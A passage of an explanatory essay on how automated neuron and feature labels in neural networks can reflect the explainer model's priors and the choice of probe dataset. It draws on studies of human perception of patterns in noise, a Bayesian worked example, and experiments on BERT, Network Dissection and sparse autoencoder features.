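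A later version of the test uses instructions based on the 2001 prompt. In *Psychosis proneness, loneliness, and hallucinations in nonclinical individuals* (2021), participants first heard *Somewhere Over the Rainbow*. The experimenters then said that the song "might be embedded in the white noise below the auditory threshold" and asked them to press a key if they thought or believed they heard it clearly. The request is strange because nobody can clearly hear a sound below the threshold of hearing, and participants had to decide for themselves what counted as hearing it.

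Merckelbach and van de Ven checked whether the students who pressed the button were simply eager to please. These students were no more sensitive to social demands than the others, but they scored higher on a questionnaire about fantasy proneness, the tendency to become absorbed in daydreams and imagination. The researchers suspected that they generally preferred odd answers and had not necessarily heard anything. Van de Ven and Merckelbach followed up with 111 students in *The role of schizotypy, mental imagery, and fantasy proneness in hallucinatory reports* (2003) and again found higher fantasy proneness among those who reported hearing the song. These students also scored higher on mental imagery, which had made no difference in 2001.

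*Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* points out that fantasy-prone people might instead really have such experiences, perhaps because they are worse at telling imagination from perception. The test can't settle this because it never plays the song, so it can't separate sensitivity from bias. The task in *Can an experimental white noise task assess psychosis vulnerability* (2018) comes closer. It mixed 25 fragments of pure noise with 25 of clearly audible speech and 25 of barely audible speech, and offered an "uncertain" button so that people who were unsure did not have to report a voice.

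### A disputed cause

In *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception*, Whitson and Galinsky (2008) proposed that people look for patterns when they feel powerless. Participants who lacked control were more likely to see images in noise, find illusory correlations in stock market information, suspect conspiracies and develop superstitions. Medical Xpress (2008) describes two of the tests. Participants who had first written about a situation they could not control believed more strongly that a superstitious act had affected how a story turned out. When they read about an employee who missed a promotion, they also tended to blame private conversations between co-workers and the boss. The effect shrank when participants affirmed their own values.

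The well-known finding that manipulating people's sense of control can increase illusory pattern perception has not held up well. In 2018, Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder reported no such increase in a series of experiments. This failure concerns one proposed motive for seeing patterns. It doesn't undermine the noise experiments, because they manipulate what people expect rather than how much control they feel.

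### Whether machines do the same

Face-detection software made similar mistakes years before chatbots did. In *Faces in Places*, 't Hart, Abresch and Einhäuser (2011) collected places in ordinary video where the Viola-Jones algorithm, then standard in digital cameras, had wrongly found a face. They showed people pairs of images for 20 milliseconds and asked them to look towards the face. People mistook the algorithm's false faces for real ones more often than they mistook places that the algorithm had correctly rejected.

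The averaging method also works on neural networks, and is faster there because a network can classify a million images in minutes. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, trained a small image network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it a million images of white noise. The network assigned every image to one of the ten digits because it had no "none" option. For each digit from 0 to 7, the average of the images assigned to it was easy to recognise as that digit. The network classified most of the images as 8, perhaps because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits.

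Averages from simpler classifiers and from networks trained on colour photographs did not look like digits, but an unrecognisable average can still contain information. Borji and Lin tested this by using the averages as crude templates for classifying real digits. The recognisable averages from the image network classified 25.8% of digits correctly, while unrecognisable ones from a simpler classifier reached 47.6%. Guessing would give 10%. In another test, they gave a million noise images with some added structure to seven networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Two of the networks put every image into a single class. This may be partly because the images were much smaller than the networks' training photographs, but an answer that a network gives by default to every image carries no information about any of them.

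Laflamme and Enns compared a network with their human participants and found that it behaved more like people using the passive strategy than like people using the active one. The network was AlexNet, an image classifier, according to Laflamme's thesis, *Superstitious perception in humans and convolutional neural networks* (2017). Its averaged images resembled those from people, though it answered more consistently than they did.

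Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images in words, are closer to explainer models. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) tested three of these models and three older kinds of image classifier on photographs of objects in which people see a face. Each model had to classify the face-like pattern as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The main analysis used face-like regions that human annotators had read as something other than human. For 400 of these, Chen and colleagues added three controls from the same photograph: a piece of the background, the region cut into an 8 × 8 grid and shuffled, and a flat patch of the region's average colour.

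They also worded the question in three ways. The first version gave only the category names, and the second described them as kinds of face, such as "a human face". The third added that the image might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. The table gives the percentage of "human" answers from two of the models.

| Model and question | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Flat colour |
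|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, names only | 11.0 | 16.8 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, kinds of face | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, hint of a face | 96.2 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL, names only | 8.8 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, kinds of face | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL, hint of a face | 80.5 | 86.0 | 98.8 | 100 |

With the second question, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL gave similar answers on the face-like regions, and only the controls clearly separate them. LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" less often as the arrangement of the features disappeared, so it was responding to that arrangement. Qwen2-VL called every flat patch human, just as it called every photograph of a real face human. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%, so it could not tell a face from a blank square.

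The list of categories was not the only cause. When Chen and colleagues asked for short descriptions of 20 flat patches, Qwen2-VL described a person in every one, such as "a person standing in a room with a white wall". It gave the same answers with no image. LLaVA-1.5 described a wall. A third model, SmolVLM, is about as small as Qwen2-VL but rarely answered "human", and when it did, the image was nearly always an intact face-like region. Size therefore doesn't explain why the models differ so much.

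The wording of the "other" category also mattered. One of the classifiers, a version of CLIP, matches an image to the category description that fits it best. It put 0.5% of the shuffled images in "other" when that meant only "none of the above", and 62% when Chen and colleagues described "other" in concrete terms, for instance as a texture or pattern.

These experiments provide little evidence about the models that write neuron labels. The largest model that Chen and colleagues tested has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the frontier models of 2026, and they asked only about faces. None of the experiments involved giving a language model random text and asking for the rule behind it, a task closer to labelling a feature that has no describable pattern.

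### When there is something to see

Because pure noise contains no letters, any letter an observer reports in it must have come from the observer. For the same reason, the rate of false reports in noise can't be applied to cases where the evidence is real but ambiguous, as it is for most features with top-activating examples. Rieth and colleagues' participants reported faces in 39% of the noise images when there were no faces to find, but in only 6% when half of the images contained one. Even the harder practice faces turned out to be easy to see, so the experiment didn't test ambiguous evidence.

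The face-like regions in the 2026 study fall in between. When the question described the categories as kinds of face, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 72% of the regions that people read as human-like and 56% of the rest, so the picture had some effect. Rewording the question had a much larger effect, moving the share of "human" answers from 11% to 96% on the same regions. But this comparison uses one set of pictures, three wordings and one model, and different pictures or wordings would change the relative size of the two effects.

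Properly measuring the balance between what people expect and what they see requires testing them on both real targets and noise, and modeling how they combine expectation with visual evidence. *Overly Strong Priors for Socially Meaningful Visual Signals* (2021) used 40 images that contained a face and 60 that did not. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to each participant's answers to estimate how strongly that person expected a face before looking.

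## How an explainer's expectations enter a label

The Bayesian model of people looking for faces combines what each person expected with what each image contained. The same approach, applied to labels, shows how an explainer can reason sensibly from accurate examples and still write the wrong label.

### Labelling as inference

An explainer has some examples, E, and must choose a concept, c. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each concept in light of the examples:

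P(c | E) ∝ P(c) × P(E | c)

P(c) is the prior. P(E | c), the likelihood, is how probable these examples would be if the feature responded to c. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the missing constant is the same for every concept, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much better one concept predicts the examples than the other does. When it is close to 1, the examples hardly matter, and the label is a projection because the explainer's prior determines it.

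This is an idealisation, because a language model writes a label one token at a time and has no list of concepts with a probability beside each. Researchers sometimes treat models as if they followed Bayes' rule. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a procedure in which GPT-4 makes a prediction from some data, the prediction is used to generate new data, and the cycle repeats. If the model reasons in a Bayesian way, the distribution of its answers should converge to its prior. The theory behind this procedure assumes that the model samples its answers at random, but *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes models that do this from models that answer deterministically. *AutoElicit* (2024) treats it as an open question whether the prior a model states when asked is the one it uses when reading examples.

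A more direct way to detect a prior is to give a model examples that fit two rules equally well. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) showed two versions of GPT-3 sixteen texts marked 0 or 1. In one test, every 1 was a positive film review and every 0 a negative restaurant review, so the marks could stand for sentiment or for subject. They then tested the models on texts for which the two rules give different answers, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both models' answers strongly favored sentiment over subject, and also favored it over length or final punctuation. Their answers showed no clear preference when the texts were possibly toxic comments.

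Si and colleagues then replaced half of the sixteen texts with ones that fitted only the rule they wanted the model to use. For a Bayesian reasoner who expected 5% of the marks to be wrong, eight such texts would favor the intended rule by about 17 billion to 1. Yet when the intended rule was the less obvious one, the version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions applied it in only 51.6% of test cases on average, up from 30.5%. The model's expectations affected its answers far more than Bayes' rule predicts, so the formula may understate the problem. Today's explainers are much more capable than GPT-3, though, and may respond better to such evidence.

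### A feature for capitalised words after a comma

Suppose a feature activates on any capitalised word directly after a comma, and the explainer is choosing between that description and "European cities". Before seeing any examples, it rates "European cities" as 1,000 times more likely. If that label were correct, the explainer would predict that 95% of the examples are cities and 5% are exceptions.

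If the comma description is right, the share of the feature's activations that fall on European cities depends on the text. To use invented numbers, the share might be 90% in travel writing, which is full of lists such as "Vienna, Prague, Budapest", and 30% in a mixture of ordinary text, where the rest fall on people, months, companies and so on.

The explainer first sees ten examples from travel writing, all cities. Each is about 1.06 times (0.95/0.90) as probable under the wrong label as under the right one. In the mixed text, three of the ten examples are cities. Each city is about 3.2 times (0.95/0.30) as probable under the wrong label, but each of the other seven words is 14 times (0.70/0.05) as probable under the right one.

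| | Travel text | Mixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds for "European cities" | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Cities among the ten examples | 10 | 3 |
| Likelihood ratio | (0.95/0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.72 | (0.95/0.30)³ × (0.05/0.70)⁷ ≈ 0.0000003 |
| Final odds | About 1,700 to 1 for the wrong label | About 3,300 to 1 for the right label |

The feature and the explainer are the same in both columns. In the travel text, the prior contributes a factor of 1,000 to the final odds, and the examples contribute a factor of only 1.72. Nine cities and one other word would still leave odds of about 810 to 1 for the wrong label. On average, it would take about 330 random examples from the travel text to make the odds even, compared with about five from the mixed text.

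The calculation leaves out the fact that all ten cities follow a comma. If only half of the city names in the travel text do so, ten in a row would be 1,024 times less probable under "European cities" than under the correct label. The odds for the wrong label would fall to about 1.7 to 1, and an eleventh example would make the correct label more likely. So the explainer makes this mistake only if it also overlooks the commas or gives them too little weight.

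That is plausible, because Si and colleagues had the most trouble steering GPT-3 towards rules unrelated to meaning. In one set of tests, the extra evidence raised the instruction-trained model's use of a rule about genre by 37 or 46 percentage points, but raised its use of rules about length, negation or shared words by at most 13 points. People may have the same weakness. An expert who inspected features for Kim and colleagues remarked that "surface-level patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones".

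Testing the label on travel text the explainer has not seen would not expose the error. European cities account for 90% of the feature's activations in that text too, so a scorer looking for cities would find 900 of every 1,000 activations. The label's recall, the share of real activations it predicts, would be 0.9 on the travel text but 0.3 on the mixed text.

Precision, the share of predicted activations that are real, could reveal the mistake even in travel text. If half of the city names follow a comma, the scorer would mark 1,800 names to find those 900 activations, giving a precision of 0.5. But *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) says that research on labelling neurons has mostly measured recall. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that broad labels with good recall and poor precision can create an "illusion" that a feature is interpretable.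 It also notes that the label "stop" scores highly for the "don't stop" neuron that OpenAI found.

### How the labelling procedure adds bias

The explainer's prior comes from its training, but researchers' choices affect how much it influences the label. Some choices weaken the evidence, and others rule out answers before the explainer receives any evidence.

Showing only the top-activating examples weakens the evidence because they may not be typical. Suppose the comma feature responds most strongly to cities, so that its top ten examples in the mixed text are all cities. An explainer that treated them as a random sample would calculate odds of about 100 million to 1 in favor of the wrong label. The mixed text, which led to the right label before, now misleads the explainer more than the travel text did.

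Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how little of a neuron's effect comes from its top examples. They switched off the neurons of an image network one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each picture. On average, the 15 pictures that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 0.258% of its total effect. One well-known labelling method uses only these 15 pictures. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its top pictures would suggest only winter sports. Top examples also tend to share broad attributes, such as the kind of object shown, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports that this leads explainers to write labels that are too vague.

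A fixed concept list gives every concept not on it a prior probability P(c) of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) enlarges Network Dissection's list of visual concepts by joining them with "and", "or" and "not", but every label is still built from concepts on the original list.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model add concepts to a predefined list. The model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The model is given the scores and proposes another concept, usually for ten rounds. For one neuron, this replaced the label "pool table" with "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the concepts the method found were missing from the predefined vocabularies. The language model's prior still affects which concepts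 it proposes, but the neuron's activations determine which one is chosen.

Most prompts ask for one short phrase. The standard prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives the explainer ten top examples and asks for one or two sentences, or in one condition at most ten words, "starting directly with the concept". Paulo and colleagues tell their explainer to be concise and not to list possible interpretations. Asking for a short phrase favours concepts that already have a name, since "European cities" fits more easily than "capitalised words directly after a comma, whatever they refer to". An explainer would also write "European cities" whether the odds in its favour were 1.7 to 1 or 1,700 to 1, so a reader could not tell whether there was a serious alternative.

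Short labels lose information even when people write them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand, with labels averaging three words. The experts used only 235 different labels and called 101 features "plural nouns". Seventy features also had a note, and more than half of these notes contained a qualification, such as "mostly" or "except", that would be lost if only the label were kept. These labels may all be true, so they are not evidence of projection, but they show how often a short phrase omits what distinguishes a feature. Asking for more detail also has risks, since *Interpreto* (2025) warns that labels can be too general or too specific depending on the prompt.

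Sample labels in the prompt suggest to the explainer what its answer should be like. Paulo and colleagues include a worked example in which the marked words are idioms such as "over the moon", and the sample label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." This label describes meaning and mood rather than spelling or position, which may encourage the explainer to look for patterns of the same kind.

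An example in the instructions could also leak directly into the label. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent that generates and edits pictures to test its ideas about an image feature. The agent's instructions mention dogs, cats and grass to show how the tools work, and warn it not to use these in a label unless they are visible in the feature's own top pictures. The warning shows that the researchers thought leakage was possible, but it is not a measurement of leakage. The instructions also tell the agent to treat an object name such as "dog" as a starting hypothesis and to check whether shape, texture, colour or background matters more.

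Even so, the agent named one feature after a petrol pump's fuel nozzle, although several of the feature's top pictures seemed to show a chainsaw handle. Stammer and colleagues concluded that the feature responded consistently to mechanical parts with handles, and that the name was too specific. The instructions did not prevent this mistake, though they may have prevented others.

Few prompts let the explainer answer "unclear". Leaving that answer out gives "no describable pattern" a prior of zero in the formula, so Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the remaining concepts, however badly they fit. If two concepts have equal priors, and one gives the examples a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a trillion, the first still ends up 1,000 times as probable as the second. People who had to find a face in half of the noise images showed a similar response bias.

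Kim and colleagues gave their experts an "Unsure" button, but each of the 16,384 features they assessed already had three machine-written labels. Each expert assigned 85 to 106 features to a final category by hand, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest. By this method, 43% to 46% of the features had no coherent pattern, though the classifier was often wrong, so the true share is uncertain. For comparison, Kim and colleagues also tried a rule that used only the labels' scores. It classified 58% of the patternless features in a hand-checked set as well explained.

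The scorer may share the explainer's expectations. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models for explaining and scoring, because an explainer that misunderstands a concept can still get a high score if the scorer misunderstands it in the same way. For example, if both models count Istanbul and Tbilisi as European cities, the label "European cities" will score well on a feature that activates on both, but it will mislead a reader who doesn't consider them European. Kim and colleagues used the same Llama model for one of their explainers and for the scorer, and argued that yes-or-no tests limit the bias. Their argument has merit, because the right answers come from the target model's activations, so a label that picks out the wrong passages can't score well just because it is plausible.

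The activations don't protect people in this way when they rely on agreement between explainers, because that agreement may come from shared biases, as it did among graphologists. One expert in the study by Kim and colleagues read a summary of the explainers' labels before looking at the examples. The expert first rejected the labels of three features and later accepted them, which the researchers attribute to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. Human reviewers can adopt the explainers' expectations if they read the labels first.

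### When a prior helps

An explainer without a prior would be worse. Ten examples that are all European cities also fit "places with a railway station", "words with fewer than twenty letters" and a list of the ten names. The list predicts the examples best, so an explainer with no preference among concepts would choose it, even though it would be useless on new text. Si and colleagues argue more generally that a model can learn a task from a few examples only if its existing bias suits the task or the prompt supplies one that does.

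A prior for familiar concepts helps when the feature does respond to one. Suppose the feature in the travel text had responded to European cities. The explainer could have seen the same ten examples, and if it overlooked the commas, they would have favoured the right label by only 1.7 to 1. The prior would have raised the odds to 1,700 to 1. The explainer would have written the same label with the same confidence, and the label would have been correct.

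Whether prior odds of 1,000 to 1 are reasonable therefore depends on the target model. If it has 1,000 features for European cities for every feature for capitalised words after commas, the explainer should choose cities and will seldom be wrong. But the explainer learned what to expect mostly from text written by people, who discuss cities far more often than punctuation, and how often people mention something is a poor guide to how many features a network has for it.

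Anyone free to choose the prior can make the formula produce any label, so the account explains a particular mistake only if someone has measured the explainer's prior separately. The account is still testable, because if the prior is responsible for a label, changing the probe dataset or the explainer should often change the label even though the feature stays the same.

We cannot use the formula to work out how often features differ from human concepts, but some clearly do. One of the experts working with Kim and colleagues found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Few explainers would expect such a rule. When the classifier extended each of the three experts' judgements to the 16,384 features, the estimated number with labels that missed a pattern in the form of the words was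 70, 820 or 1,187, depending on the expert.

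## What happens when the probe dataset changes

Several groups of researchers have changed only the probe dataset, keeping the network and the labelling method fixed. As the Bayesian account predicts, the labels changed, often to something unrelated. This is weaker evidence of projection than it seems, because in the best-measured case a simple calculation produced the labels without any explainer model, and about half of them still changed.

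### One neuron in four collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that turns sentences into vectors instead of continuing them. They took sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, the question-answering benchmark QNLI, Wikipedia, and the novels in the Toronto BookCorpus. For each corpus, annotators read the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and described any pattern they saw.

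The explainers here were people, and they often found a clear pattern, but the pattern could differ between corpora. The top sentences for neuron 221 suggested one concept in one corpus and a different one in another, and on average the annotators found 2.5 patterns per neuron. Someone who had seen only one corpus would have had a plausible label and no reason to doubt it. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, in which a neuron seems to encode one simple concept but encodes something much more complex.

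Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion. Sparse autoencoder features may also produce it, since they too are directions in activation space, but training selects those directions, so they may be less prone to it than arbitrary ones.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have vectors that are close together, and each corpus covers only a narrow part of the space of possible English sentences. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and to share a topic.

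In this invented example, each sentence has a position given by two numbers, x and y, and a neuron's activation is x + y. The last column shows x − y, an arbitrarily chosen direction.

| Corpus | Sentences about | Position (x, y) | Neuron, x + y | Arbitrary direction, x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Cooking | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Questions | Visas | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Questions | Mathematics | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
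| Novels | Conversations | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |
| Novels | Storms | (1, 3) | 4 | −2 |
| Novels | Fights | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The neuron's top sentences are all about visas in the questions and all about storms in the novels. Both descriptions of the top sentences are correct, but the neuron only adds two numbers and has no particular connection with either topic. The arbitrary direction looks just as meaningful, since its top sentences are about visas in one corpus and fights in the other.

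As with the travel writing, testing the label "visas" on new sentences from the same corpus would not expose the error; someone would have to test it on a novel.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish concepts that a direction represents in any text from those it represents only within one dataset or one small region of activation space. In the example, the concept "visas" applies only within the questions. They recommend testing any hypothesis about a neuron on several datasets.

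They also considered annotator error as a source of the illusion. People who expect a pattern may find one in unrelated sentences, as the participants in the noise experiments did. But the geometric explanation doesn't require annotator error. The visa sentences really are about visas, and an annotator with no preconceptions would report the same thing. The mistake is assuming that a pattern in the top sentences from one corpus holds for the neuron in general.

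### Pool tables and horses

The clearest numbers come from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), which studied a ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues labelled its neurons with Network Dissection, which gives each neuron the concept whose annotated regions best overlap the neuron's strongest activations. They ran it once on 19,733 pictures from ADE20k and once on 10,103 from Pascal. Both datasets are parts of Broden, the collection that Bau and colleagues assembled for the original method.

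In the network's second-to-last layer, 123 neurons had a label that passed the usual threshold of 0.04 on both datasets. According to the main text, 60 of them (49%) received very different labels from the two datasets, but the paper's supplement gives the number as 69 (56%). Both counts depend on a judgment about when two labels are "very different". For example, the supplement's list includes two neurons labelled "car" on ADE20k and "bus" on Pascal, which not everyone would count.

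Most cases are less debatable. The first neuron below received similar labels, and the other four did not.

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | Score on ADE20k | Score on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | Computer | TV | 0.079 | 0.251 |
| 446 | Pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 239 | Pool table | Horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 384 | Washer | Bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 257 | Tent | Bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

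Explanations of whole predictions were just as unstable. Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained the network's choice of scene as a weighted sum of the concepts present in a picture. For ice hockey arenas, the most important concepts included grandstands, goals and ice rinks when the probe dataset was ADE20k, but were playthings and roads when it was Pascal.

In a third test, the researchers took 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both datasets, such as ceilings, rocks and people. For each concept, they used each dataset to find the direction in activation space that best separates pictures containing the concept from pictures without it. The directions worked well on the dataset they came from, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078 according to the text, or 0.087 according to the accompanying table. A cosine similarity of 1 means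 the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. The highest value was 0.267, for ceilings.

This third result is harder to interpret than the changed labels. The layer has 512 neurons, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the pairs were a little more alike than random pairs. In so many dimensions, quite different directions can also separate the same pictures about equally well. Two halves of ADE20k might therefore give dissimilar directions too, so some of the difference may not come from what the datasets contain.

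Pascal and ADE20k contain very different pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on the bed and little else, while ADE20k's show the whole room. When the researchers explained why the network recognises cornfields, "dog" was among the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

Network Dissection also highlights the strongest 0.5% of a neuron's activations on any dataset, so if the dataset has none of the things the neuron responds to most, the method highlights whatever it responds to next most strongly. And a rare concept can't get a high score however well the neuron detects it. Suppose pool tables cover 0.01% of a dataset's pixels and a neuron highlights every one of those pixels. The shared area is 0.01% and the total area is 0.5%, so the score is 0.02, half the 0.04 the method requires.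 A concept must cover at least 0.02% of the pixels, equivalent to two whole pictures in a collection of 10,000, for any neuron to qualify as its detector.

Another sample from the same dataset would also change a few labels by chance, and repeated resampling can measure how many.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with data similar to its training data, and offer a way to measure the similarity. They retrained the network's final layer on each probe dataset to imitate the network's own predictions. The retrained version agreed with the original 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k seems closer to the training data. This is only a weak reason to prefer "pool table" to "horse" as the label for neuron 239, because a gap of 12 percentage points across whole datasets is little evidence about one neuron, and neither figure is close to 100%.

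### Three readings of a changed label

At least three things could explain why neuron 239 is a pool table detector on one dataset and a horse detector on the other.

The neuron may respond strongly to both pool tables and horses. Each dataset would then reveal whichever it has more of, so each label would be true but incomplete. A dataset with plenty of both would show both responses.

The datasets may lack the right concept, because nobody annotated it or because hardly any pictures show it. Hypothetically, the neuron might respond to a broad shape on four legs, which neither set of annotations includes. Each label would then be the nearest available name, and it would fail on pictures that show the shape without the named object, or the object without the shape.

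The label may instead change because the explainer filled a gap with a familiar concept, as with the capitalised words in travel writing, and a different familiar concept fits the new examples. Only this cause of a changed label involves projection. It can be recognised because another explainer with different expectations would label the same examples differently.

Network Dissection can't fill gaps with familiar concepts, because it only computes overlaps and gives no concept on its list preference over another. The 60 or 69 changed labels therefore show how much data and vocabulary can affect labels without a language model's prior. A language model might label the same neurons better or worse, but a change in its labels between two datasets would not by itself show that it had projected anything.

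Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the labels changed because the neurons had several meanings. They checked whether each of the 69 neurons also passed the threshold for the label it had received from the other dataset, and only seven did. Neuron 239, for example, scored 0.069 for pool tables and 0.011 for horses on ADE20k, but 0.000 for pool tables and 0.171 for horses on Pascal. The researchers concluded that multiple meanings do not explain the changes.

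Even the seven exceptions are doubtful cases of multiple meanings. They include the pairs table and wine glass, water and boat, waterfall and mountain, and bed and curtain. The two things in each pair often appear together in photographs, so the neuron may respond to one kind of scene that contains both.

On the other hand, the check could easily have missed neurons that do have several meanings. A second meaning that is rare in a dataset can't reach 0.04, for the reason given above. Naming is another problem. For 18 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane" or "train", and in all 18 cases that label scores zero on ADE20k. These zeros probably reflect only that ADE20k uses other names for these things, since the same supplement labels other neurons "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" on ADE20k.

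The check also covers only the strongest 0.5% of activations, and neurons often respond to other things more weakly. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and labelled each range separately. They inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Earlier work that looked only at the highest activations had put the share at 31%. One neuron had labels involving windmills, closets and amusement parks, depending on how active it was. La Rosa and colleagues warn that such judgements are subjective and the figures are only indicative.

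The first two readings can therefore both be true of the same neuron, because it can have two meanings and the dataset can lack one of them. For example, a neuron might respond most strongly to windmills and less strongly to closets. On a dataset without windmills, closets would move into the top 0.5% and become the label. At the usual threshold, neither dataset would show both meanings, and Ramaswamy and colleagues took this pattern as evidence against multiple meanings.

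The results support the missing-concept reading best for neurons like 446. Its score of 0.193 for pool tables on ADE20k is nearly five times the threshold, so the match is unlikely to be an accident. On Pascal, its score for pool tables is 0.006, and its label changes to TV detector with a score much lower than 0.193. The simplest explanation is that Pascal has very few pool tables, and TVs were the closest match among the remaining concepts.

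A smaller experiment changed the vocabulary but kept the pictures the same. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) followed three neurons while a ResNet18 learned to classify the same kinds of scene. They used a labelling method that matches activations to words using a model trained on images and captions, so it needs no annotated regions. When they replaced Broden's concept names with the 20,000 most common English words, all three neurons ended up near the same reference words as before, such as "plane" and "stairs". This suggests that a wider vocabulary changes little if the pictures stay the same. But the experiment covered only three neurons, and being near the same reference word is a looser standard than receiving the same label.

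### Features in today's language models

Most of the evidence concerns single neurons in old networks. Researchers have begun to ask similar questions about sparse autoencoder features, but few have repeated the full experiment of labelling the same features twice from different data. The closest large comparison, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that a feature's label score on one corpus poorly predicted its score on another. This is perhaps partly because some features are specific to one kind of text.

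Many published labels for such features are on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a feature and the examples behind its label. *From Input to Output* (2026) shows that those examples can omit tokens that activate the feature. Its method places candidate tokens one at a time in short template sentences, rather than searching for them in a corpus, and measures whether the feature responds. One feature responded to "endforeach", a programming keyword that appeared in none of its Neuronpedia examples. For another, a scan through the whole vocabulary found no activation until the researchers added a context with the word "Despite", after which some tokens activated it.

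These cases support the missing-concept reading, although *From Input to Output* points out that "endforeach" may well occur in the underlying corpus and be missing only from the examples the method kept. The explainer can't name something it has not been shown, so a bigger corpus would not help if the method still kept only a few examples.

Specialised data is a harsher test of the labels. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examines language models that grade summaries. The researchers identified 140 features in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, as selective for one or more grading criteria and looked up their labels on Neuronpedia. One small model had written all the labels from top-activating examples. Of the 113 features that had a label, only a few had one plainly about writing quality, such as "writing style, tone, and polish" or "errors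 and mistakes". Most of the labels had little to do with evaluation and were about things like numbers and code.

All three readings fit the labels. A feature could respond to code in general text and to badly organised summaries when the model is grading. The examples behind the labels may have included hardly any summaries with grades, so the explainer couldn't have inferred the right concept from them. Or there may have been no clear theme, and the explainer wrote "numbers" because the examples contained numbers. Some of the labels may be right, since several mention ratings or scales from 1 to 5, and a model that grades a summary is about to write a number. Relabelling the same features from graded summaries would show whether the data was responsible. To find out whether the explainer had supplied a theme that the examples lacked, the researchers would need to show the original examples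 to a different explainer.

Changing the language or alphabet allows a more controlled comparison, because the meaning can stay the same while the text changes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert one to the other letter by letter. The researchers compared which features were active on the same content in different languages, scripts and wordings. In the best case, 57% of the features active on at least one of two versions were active on both, compared with 13% for a random baseline.

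The overlap suggests that many features respond to meaning, and a label written from one version has a fair chance of applying to the other. But the remaining 43 features were active on only one version. If an explainer labels one of these by its topic, the label is too broad, because the feature is not active on the same topic in another language or script. Examples from a single language would not reveal this, so the explainer would have to guess whether the feature responds to the topic in general or only in that language, and the topic alone makes a shorter and more familiar label.

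The choice of data affects a sparse autoencoder's features before labelling begins, because the autoencoder learns them from a corpus. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains one on the vectors of a medical search system and examines how well its features transfer to five text collections it was not trained on. It reports that the level of sparsity can help reduce overfitting to the training corpus. The label of an overfitted feature may be accurate on that corpus but useless elsewhere, and neither a better explainer nor better-chosen examples would fix this.

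## What happens when the explainer changes

When a label changes with the probe dataset, the explainer may not be the cause. Changing only the explainer is a cleaner test, because if two models read the same ten passages and name different concepts, the passages can't explain the difference. Several research groups have done this, but most compared how well the labels score, which is easier than comparing what they mean.

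### Two explainers, the same ten passages

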